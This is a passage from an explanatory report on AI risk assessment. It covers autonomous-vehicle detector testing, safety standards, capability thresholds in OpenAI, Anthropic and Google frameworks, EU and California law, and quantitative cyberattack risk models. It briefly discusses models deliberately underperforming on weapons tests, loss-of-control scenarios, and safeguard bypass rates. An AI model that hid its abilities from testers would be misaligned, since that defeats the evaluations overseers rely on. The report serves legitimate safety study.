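That leaves 6 metres, which the car covers in 0.43 seconds. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, starting as the person steps out, and, for simplicity, that a single detection applies the brakes at once. The car stops in time if the detector finds the person in any of the first five images. If the detector first finds the person in the sixth image, the car hits the person at about 14 km/h. If it first finds the person in the eleventh, the speed at impact is about 41 km/h.

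One missed image is therefore harmless, and the danger lies in a run of misses. If the detector misses 1% of images and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of five in a row is:

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion

But the five images show the same person in the same coat against the same sky, all within half a second. Whatever caused the first miss is probably still there for the fifth. Suppose that in 1% of encounters the sun is low enough to make the detector miss 90% of images, and that in all other encounters it misses only 0.1%. The average miss rate is still about 1%. The probability of five misses in a row is now almost entirely due to the low sun:

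0.01 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.006, or about one in 170

This is nearly 60 million times the first answer, for a detector with the same score on the same kind of test. An assessor who knows only the average miss rate can't tell which answer is closer to the truth. She needs to test sequences of images and break the results down by condition.

A second sensor reduces the risk only if it can trigger the brakes on its own. Suppose a radar misses one person in a hundred, whatever the light. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake only when both miss the person, and the probability of that falls to about one in 17,000. Designers may prefer to require detection by both sensors because this prevents needless braking, but then the car fails to brake if either sensor misses the person, and the probability rises to about one in 63.

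The figure of one in 17,000 again depends on independence, this time between camera and radar failures. But a parked van can hide a child from both sensors. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and the IEC is adding requirements on such failures to the hardware part of IEC 61508's third edition.

### Guidance written for AI

ISO 21448 describes what a car maker should look for, but contains much less about how to build and check a learned component. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both car standards to AI. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a life cycle for datasets and advice on monitoring after release. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, in keeping with the view that hazards are properties of systems rather than of individual components.

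ISO/PAS 8800 states that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so each project has to make its own argument for safety. This gives an auditor less to check than a list of 83 methods does. The document is also a "publicly available specification", which is a step below a full standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

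UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires the company to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, and it lists many things the case should consider. It sets no minimum performance level for the product. The third edition came out in 2023.

Outside the car industry, the main reference is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional protections around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is enough for class III.

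TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. DIN lists a first part devoted to requirements, and the comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, gives a draft scope that includes class I software, and class II software if developers also meet the requirements of TS 22440. For class III, the scope covers only the hardware that runs the software. IEC registered the final texts of the hardware and software parts for approval in May and June 2026. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is finished, developers of class II software will have to meet requirements that are not yet final.

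The same draft requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards. ISO 21448, by contrast, leaves attacks to a separate security standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), free guidance that gives teams a procedure to follow but is not a standard. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verifying the model and deploying it. At each stage, the team produces evidence and part of the safety argument. For the pedestrian detector, the second stage could turn "the car must stop for people" into a requirement about runs of misses, such as "miss a person within 50 metres in at most one of any five consecutive images". Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS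 for their simulated pedestrian braking system.

### Searching for scenarios nobody thought of

Adversarial testing is used in this process mainly through simulator searches, which can find unknown hazardous scenarios. The engineer defines a score for how close each run came to an accident, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The search program runs a batch of random scenarios, keeps the worst ones, combines and alters them, and runs the results as the next batch. After many rounds, it often finds collisions that the team would not have thought to script.

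*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) used an improved evolutionary search to test an automatic emergency brake from industry in a simulator. Between rounds of the search, the program fitted a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, to find where the dangerous scenarios clustered, and then concentrated the search there. It found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary evolutionary search did.

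The 78% compares two search programs on one system, so it doesn't measure how often the brake fails or how many dangerous scenarios remain. The decision tree may be the more useful result because it describes the conditions that the simulated crashes have in common. That description points towards a triggering condition, which engineers can try to design out, whereas a list of crashes is hard to act on.

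Robustness tests are simpler. The tester takes images in which the detector correctly finds a person and makes them darker, blurrier or foggier until the detector misses the person, as *AegisBench* did with its darkened search-and-rescue images. She can also attack the detector with tiny, calculated changes to the pixels.

Critics object that worst-case inputs may never occur on the road. A search for the most dangerous scenarios can easily produce a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a lorry, in fog, on a bend. Testing that scene takes time away from testing ordinary crossings, where most injuries happen.

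Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most probable route to failure. It rewards the search program for causing a collision but penalises it for every unlikely event along the way. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk and compared two search methods. The one based on deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable, and needed fewer simulator runs. These probabilities depend on the engineers' model of how pedestrians move and how sensors err, so if that model is wrong, the ranking of failures will be too.

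Rare scenarios also add up across a fleet. If a scenario occurs once every ten million kilometres, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year will encounter it about 100 times a year.

The objection is much stronger against calculated pixel changes. Weather does not produce them, so they are weak evidence about accidents. They matter mainly if the threat model includes someone who might attack the car.

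Once a search has found a plausible scenario, the company has to address it. If the car can't detect people against a low sun, the company can retrain the detector, add a sensor or switch off self-driving in the hour before sunset. The last option is quick but makes the car harder to sell, so developers who depend on those sales have a reason not to search thoroughly. Smith and colleagues recommend an assessment team that is independent of the developers, partly so that nobody's career suffers for what the team finds.

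## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with a chat assistant's help, so developers can't estimate the likelihood of such a catastrophe from past cases. Many instead measure what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and commit to adding protection when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements.

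### The case for measuring ability

Before release, developers can test a model's abilities, such as whether it can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure or break into a practice network, and get results within weeks. They can't observe how many people want to build a weapon or how many of those people would give up halfway.

Capability is also necessary for this kind of harm. If a model helps a would-be attacker no more than a search engine does, it adds almost nothing to the risk, however many malicious users it has. A developer can conclude this without estimating any probabilities.

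The other argument for thresholds is that a developer can set them before it is under pressure to release a model. If it waits until the model is finished to decide what counts as too dangerous, it has already paid for the training, and its rivals may be about to release their own models. If it publishes the threshold beforehand, outsiders can at least check whether it kept to it.

The record only partly supports this second argument. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops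 while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A company that is free to rewrite a threshold can loosen it, but Anthropic publishes every version with the changes marked, so it can't do this without readers being able to see it.

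### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts from the size of the harm. Severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If an assistant's bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time, no single incident would reach either figure. The framework addresses catastrophes, so a developer needs a separate process for harms that accumulate over many incidents.

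OpenAI covers four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Within a category it describes tiers of ability. In simplified form, two of the sets are:

| Tier | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
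| 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Meaningful help that enables a novice with basic training to create a known threat | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, with no human involved |

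The loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory. OpenAI has not worked out tiers for manipulation, and it thinks developers may handle that risk better by monitoring use after release.

OpenAI measures how much a model helps the novice in tier 2 by comparison with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. The fixed date matters because, if testers compared each model with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could take models from harmless to dangerous without any single release looking like much of a change.

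OpenAI uses proxy tests because nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chat assistant can make a real weapon. It decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Some of these tests can help show that a model is below the threshold but can't show that it is above. For example, a model that fails written questions about laboratory work probably can't coach a novice through it, but a model that answers them all might still be a poor coach. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as red teaming by human experts and more expensive outside tests, before making an overall judgement.

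Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. It can involve better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training, and people keep finding new techniques after a model is released. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

In a hypothetical example, the warning score on a laboratory test is 60%. A model scores 48% with plain prompts, and 56% with a search tool and several attempts at each question. If better techniques later added 5 to 10 points to earlier models' scores, the testers can't rule out that this model will reach 60%. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

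Anthropic followed the same principle with its model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the company activated stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop weapons. The principle guards against complacency, but it may also lead a developer to put filters on a harmless model, which then refuses biologists' legitimate questions.

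OpenAI's rules conflict slightly. If every measured score is only a lower bound, a low score can't strictly rule anything out, so the developer has to add a safety margin. The framework requires one but doesn't specify its size. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation, and won't release a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. But the framework doesn't state what probability of harm would be acceptable.

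### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The newest version Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, dated 17 April.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
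|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | May 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What counts as a hazard | A tier of ability in one of four categories | An ability, sometimes combined with how people use the system | The minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path |
| Likelihood | Estimated for three categories | Discussed as part of the risk left after protections | Considered when judging the risk left after protections |
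| Red-team results | Evidence about both ability and safeguards | A continuing check on safeguards, with findings in risk reports | Evidence about how well safeguards hold |

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both have one.

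Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act covertly. The same model could therefore be above the threshold inside an AI company but below it in a small shop. Safety engineers similarly treat a hazard as a property of a whole system in a stated environment.

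Anthropic's last threshold concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. One way to reach it is for two years' worth of AI progress to happen in one year, plausibly because of automation, with progress seeming likely to keep accelerating. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better methods each year, for a combined factor of 9. At double speed, they would gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

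That definition has been difficult to apply. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It relied on a forecast because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But outsiders can rerun a test more easily than they can check a private forecast.

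Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It sets them by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need. An alert threshold just below each level is meant to signal that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 of the framework added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026) counts five critical levels and two tracked ones.

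All three frameworks consider the likelihood of harm once a model has crossed a threshold. Google considers how likely people are to misuse the model, how likely they are to get around its safeguards, and how often similar events have happened. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain but uses them to rank scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mostly expresses likelihood in words, and rates severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". None of the frameworks sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

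Google also considers what rival models can do. It reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if a similar one with weaker safeguards is already public. This is often true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic allows similar comparisons, but requires its board and an independent trust to approve any risk report that depends heavily on them. It also promises to acknowledge when the total risk is high, even if its own share is small.

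The frameworks are vaguer about red-team results. Google uses these results to judge whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and for a critical level it also requires a safety case. Anthropic combines red teaming with bug bounties and intelligence about real attackers. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding at least as many serious ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run from April to September. That makes its tests harder to pass, but no framework sets an attack success rate above which a model must not be released.

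### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, these duties have applied since August 2025.

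The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result is acceptable. Much of the detail is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers can sign voluntarily and use to show that they comply. A signatory first identifies systemic risks and writes scenarios for them. Its analysis of each risk then has five parts:

- gathering information that doesn't depend on the model, such as research and data on past incidents;
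- evaluating the model, for example with benchmarks, red teaming or studies of how much it helps people;
- modelling the steps by which the risk could lead to harm;
- estimating the probability and severity of the harm;
- monitoring the model after release.

The signatory then compares the result with criteria it has set in advance, adds a safety margin and decides whether to go ahead. The Code requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, which is why OpenAI's framework has them. But signatories must also estimate probability, even if they set thresholds. The estimate can be a number, a position in a risk matrix or a word such as "unlikely".

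California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against them and apply protections. Developers must follow their framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from this law, but the law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

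SB 53 mainly makes a developer's own promises enforceable. It doesn't prescribe specific thresholds or require red teaming. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic covers its duties under SB 53 in a separate document and describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

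### Drawing out ability and testing safeguards

Under these frameworks, adversarial testers try to find everything a model can do without its safeguards, and they attack the released version to see whether the safeguards work.

Developers can make mistakes if they confuse tests of a model's abilities with tests of its safeguards. If testers ask a model with safeguards for help with a pathogen and it refuses, they learn something about its refusals but almost nothing about its knowledge. A developer who scores that refusal as low ability could wrongly conclude that the safeguard is unnecessary and leave it out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers ability tests and the robustness of safeguards in separate chapters. It also has a section on whether the model recognised the weapons tests and deliberately did badly, since a model can hide an ability even without safeguards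 that make it refuse.

The two kinds of result enter the risk assessment at different points. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of novices who try to make a certain weapon succeed without AI, and that 5% would succeed with an unprotected model. Suppose also that the safeguards let one in ten of them get the model's full help. On average, the model then adds:

(5% − 1%) × 0.1 = 0.4 percentage points

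If the testers find better ways to use the unprotected model and conclude that 9% would succeed with it, the assessed added risk doubles to 0.8 points, because the testing revealed more capability for the safeguards to block. Suppose a skilled red team then attacks the safeguards and mostly fails, so the assessor now thinks only one in twenty people would get past them. The added risk falls back to 0.4 points.

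If testing is rushed or otherwise poor, the model will seem less capable than it is and its safeguards will seem stronger than they are. Both errors favour release. OpenAI's lower-bound rule corrects for the first error. Its framework doesn't also assume that attackers will get past the safeguards at least as often as the red team did, though that assumption is sensible when attackers have more time and can share what works.

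Google assesses its thresholds for AI research differently from its others. It assumes that outsiders may put far more effort than its testers into getting a model to help with weapons, but it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google into using models for AI research. So for the AI research thresholds, it can also consider how much its own research has sped up.

Safeguards also matter less if someone steals the model. Anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned, may be able to remove the refusal training and run it without filters. The risk then depends much more on what the model can do than on its safeguards, so the frameworks also call for stronger security for more capable models. Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups for models that reach its weapons, cyberattack or manipulation levels, and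 stronger security for models that can speed up or automate AI research.

### The objection that ability isn't risk

Critics object that a threshold measures what a model can do, while the harm also depends on who uses it, how many people use it and what else they need to cause harm. A model just above a threshold that only 50 vetted scientists can use is probably less dangerous than one just below it with a billion users. Google recognises that the scale of a release matters. In September 2026 it initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Limiting access in this way could reduce the risk without changing the model's capabilities.

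Without an estimate of risk, it is also hard to tell how much a safeguard helps. If a new filter cuts a red team's success rate from 20% to 2%, the risk has not necessarily fallen to a tenth of what it was. It may hardly have fallen at all if one of the remaining methods works reliably and somebody posts it on a forum. And if most would-be attackers give up after the first refusal, the old safeguards may already have stopped nearly all of them, leaving few attacks for the new filter to prevent.

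Developers reply that thresholds are meant to trigger action, not measure risk. Google describes its critical levels as one component of its decision and acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. In 2024, it dropped some of its numerical rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing couldn't support them. Its policy now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold.

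Car safety engineers accept a similar compromise with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which isn't an estimate of risk either. But the ASIL is based partly on ratings of exposure and controllability, and most capability thresholds have no equivalent of these.

The developers' reply is convincing about when to add protection. A company that can't estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic can still recognise when its model becomes able to help with one, and act before anybody gets hurt. The reply is much weaker about how much protection is enough, because the company decides that itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises Google for relying on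 internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

Outside reviewers can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether its reasoning is coherent. To check how much a filter reduces risk, they would also need estimates that thresholds were meant to let developers avoid: how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will get past the filter, and how many of those will succeed.

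## Numerical risk models

Some researchers think developers should estimate risks in numbers, even when the numbers are rough. The nuclear power and aviation industries already do this. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can't confirm such a low rate by observation, so they have to calculate it.

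### Following a chain of events

The usual technique is probabilistic risk assessment. The assessor breaks an accident into a chain of events, estimates a probability for each and multiplies them. She can draw an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and branches according to whether each protection works. She can also draw a fault tree, which works back from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

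Say, with invented figures, that a reactor loses power from the grid once every ten years. On one such occasion in 1,000 the backup generators fail to start, and in one out of ten of those cases the staff fail to restore power in time. The expected rate of damage to the core is:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years, so this reactor passes comfortably. But the engineers may not know the generators' failure rate precisely. If it could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the answer ranges from once in a million years to once in 10,000, and the reactor might miss the benchmark. When several figures are uncertain, assessors use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each figure from its plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times, which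 gives a range of possible results.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the research organisation SaferAI, recounts how numerical risk modelling entered nuclear regulation. Regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that such an accident was sufficiently improbable, which required estimating its probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of these probabilities in 1975. The study drew intense criticism, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979.

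The study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such events, so the study's ranking of causes was useful even though its totals were in dispute. This is a single case, chosen by people who favour the method, but it gives good reason not to dismiss a rough model just because its total is uncertain.

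### Listing hazards without a list of parts

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from "aspects" of the AI system, because such a system has no pumps or valves to analyze and may fail in ways that nobody included in the fault tree. The aspects are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as send emails or move money) and the areas of life it could affect.

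For each aspect, the assessor considers how the system's strengths and weaknesses could each cause harm. The bank's chat assistant might be persuasive enough to talk customers into loans they can't afford, or bad enough at arithmetic to quote them the wrong interest. Working through the aspects in order makes her less likely to miss a hazard that nobody is discussing. She then traces how each aspect could lead to harm in society, and works backwards from potential harms to the aspects that would make them possible.

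There are few past failures from which to calculate precise rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues use bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude. They suggest calculating likelihood as the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it, times the probability that the misuse leads to harm. With invented values:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

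An assessor might record a hazard's likelihood as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". If the true probability of misuse is 15%, the band stays the same. She then combines likelihood and severity in a ten-level risk matrix, where a hazard near the edge of a band can still end up in the wrong cell.

Red-team results are one of several inputs to a numerical risk model. To assess whether a system could get unauthorised access to sensitive information, for example, an assessor would combine a theoretical analysis of the possible routes with tests of which routes work. She would also record her assumptions, so that a reader can tell which estimates to revise if an assumption proves wrong.

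The main drawback is the work required. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming. Their own method covers fewer scenarios and estimates each in more detail.

### SaferAI's models of nine cyberattacks

SaferAI published its first full application of that method, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. The paper models nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent e-mails to states stealing secrets. Two involve ransomware, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The team favoured common, realistic attacks and kept only those where they expected AI to make a difference.

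Each model multiplies four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success = expected damage per year

To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and the probability for each step assumes that the previous ones worked. Here is an invented ransomware attack:

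- The attacker gets into the network: 30%
- Once inside, gains an administrator's powers: 50%
- Then spreads to other machines: 60%
- Then locks the files: 55%

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.55 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

If AI raises only the first figure, to 60%, the overall probability doubles to about 10%. When an attacker can try two methods for the same step, the model uses the probability that at least one works. If a fraudulent e-mail works 20% of the time and a software flaw 12.5%, and the two are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in is 0.2 + 0.125 − (0.2 × 0.125), or 30%.

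The team first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from threat reports and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate how AI would change the factors, they used two benchmarks that measure hacking skill, because no benchmark measures how much an AI model helps a ransomware gang. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programmes. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

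Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting estimates from specialists. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, which required about 50 estimates from each expert (ten factors at five levels of AI ability). For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay in that range, and their reasons. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop and separately gave a second round of estimates. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

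For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts with a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five different specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. It calculated each total using values that all came from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stayed together. The spread of the totals therefore reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

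### What the models found

With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in the one with fraudulent e-mails. None of the four factors drove the increase in all seven. The team had chosen scenarios where they expected AI to help attackers, so the result does not mean that AI worsens seven in nine kinds of cyberattack.

The estimated damage was lower with AI than without it for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that the AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the average by cutting off rare, very large losses. If 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million. Without the one large loss, it is $100,000. At least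 part of the difference may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also diverged more as the AI's assumed ability increased. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges. One gave a figure only a third of the estimate without AI, which they had apparently overlooked, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

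Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human estimate, the total is an eighth of the human total. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low.

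Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but they think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. That is reasonable if the simulated experts' estimates are too low by about the same factor in every scenario, because the ranking then stays the same. But nobody can check this, because there are human estimates for only one scenario.

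One of the two benchmarks, Cybench, has since become too easy. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report a top score of about 93%, which leaves little room to tell newer models apart. They prefer a test that requires a model to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model from before 2026 completed all 32, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in six out of ten attempts. This test measures the whole chain of steps directly, so nobody has to guess a probability for each one, though a model that succeeds on a practice network may still fail against a real company.

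### The factor red teaming would have to supply

An invented example shows what these models leave out. Fifty criminals attack small businesses, and each successful attack causes $200,000 of damage. With AI, they make more attempts and succeed more often:

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 4 | 5% | $200,000 | $2 million |
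| With AI | 50 | 6 | 10% | $200,000 | $6 million |

Now suppose the AI's safeguards fail for one attacker in five, and the other four carry on as before:

0.2 × $6 million + 0.8 × $2 million = $2.8 million

The safeguards prevent $3.2 million of the $4 million that AI would otherwise add. The "one in five" figure is therefore among the most important numbers in the calculation, and it would have to come from red teaming. Murray and colleagues leave this factor out and assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, so their results correspond to the $6 million. They justify this on the grounds that determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models, but add that the factor will matter more as safeguards improve.

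Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, but the calculation requires the share of attackers who succeed at least once. If 20% of attempts get past the safeguards and each criminal makes ten independent attempts, 89% of criminals get through at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the expected damage is nearly $5.6 million.

The total damage also depends on which attackers get through. If the ten who succeed are the most skilled and already cause half of the damage, the damage they cause rises from $1 million to $3 million while the others still cause $1 million. The total is then $4 million, although the proportion getting through is still one in five. A red team could help by reporting how much time and skill a bypass took and whether other people could reuse it. The assessor would still need a threat model to estimate from this what share of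 attackers would get through.

Anterola and colleagues include access as a single multiplier on the harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's online service, lower for one restricted to vetted users, and possibly above 1 for one that people can download and modify. With their central figures, keeping the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the level for public access.

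Many of the inputs are the paper's own illustrative assumptions. The 1.5% target also depends on an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The target would be about 7.5% at the low end of that range and 0.75% at the high end. To check whether a real access scheme meets such a target, auditors would need data such as how often identity checks admit the wrong people, users evade monitoring and criminals take over accounts. Red teams can measure some of this, but few report it.

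### False precision and useful disagreement

A figure like $2.8 million looks more reliable than the guesses it is based on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. More detail can create a false sense of accuracy, because the result may depend heavily on assumptions with little evidence.

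In the example, suppose each of the four factors behind the $6 million could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the equivalent range for the total is a factor of about nine either way, or roughly $700,000 to $54 million. But if the experts have underestimated the AI's abilities, all four factors may be too low together. If each is three times too low, the true total would be 3⁴, or 81, times the estimate, which is nearly $500 million.

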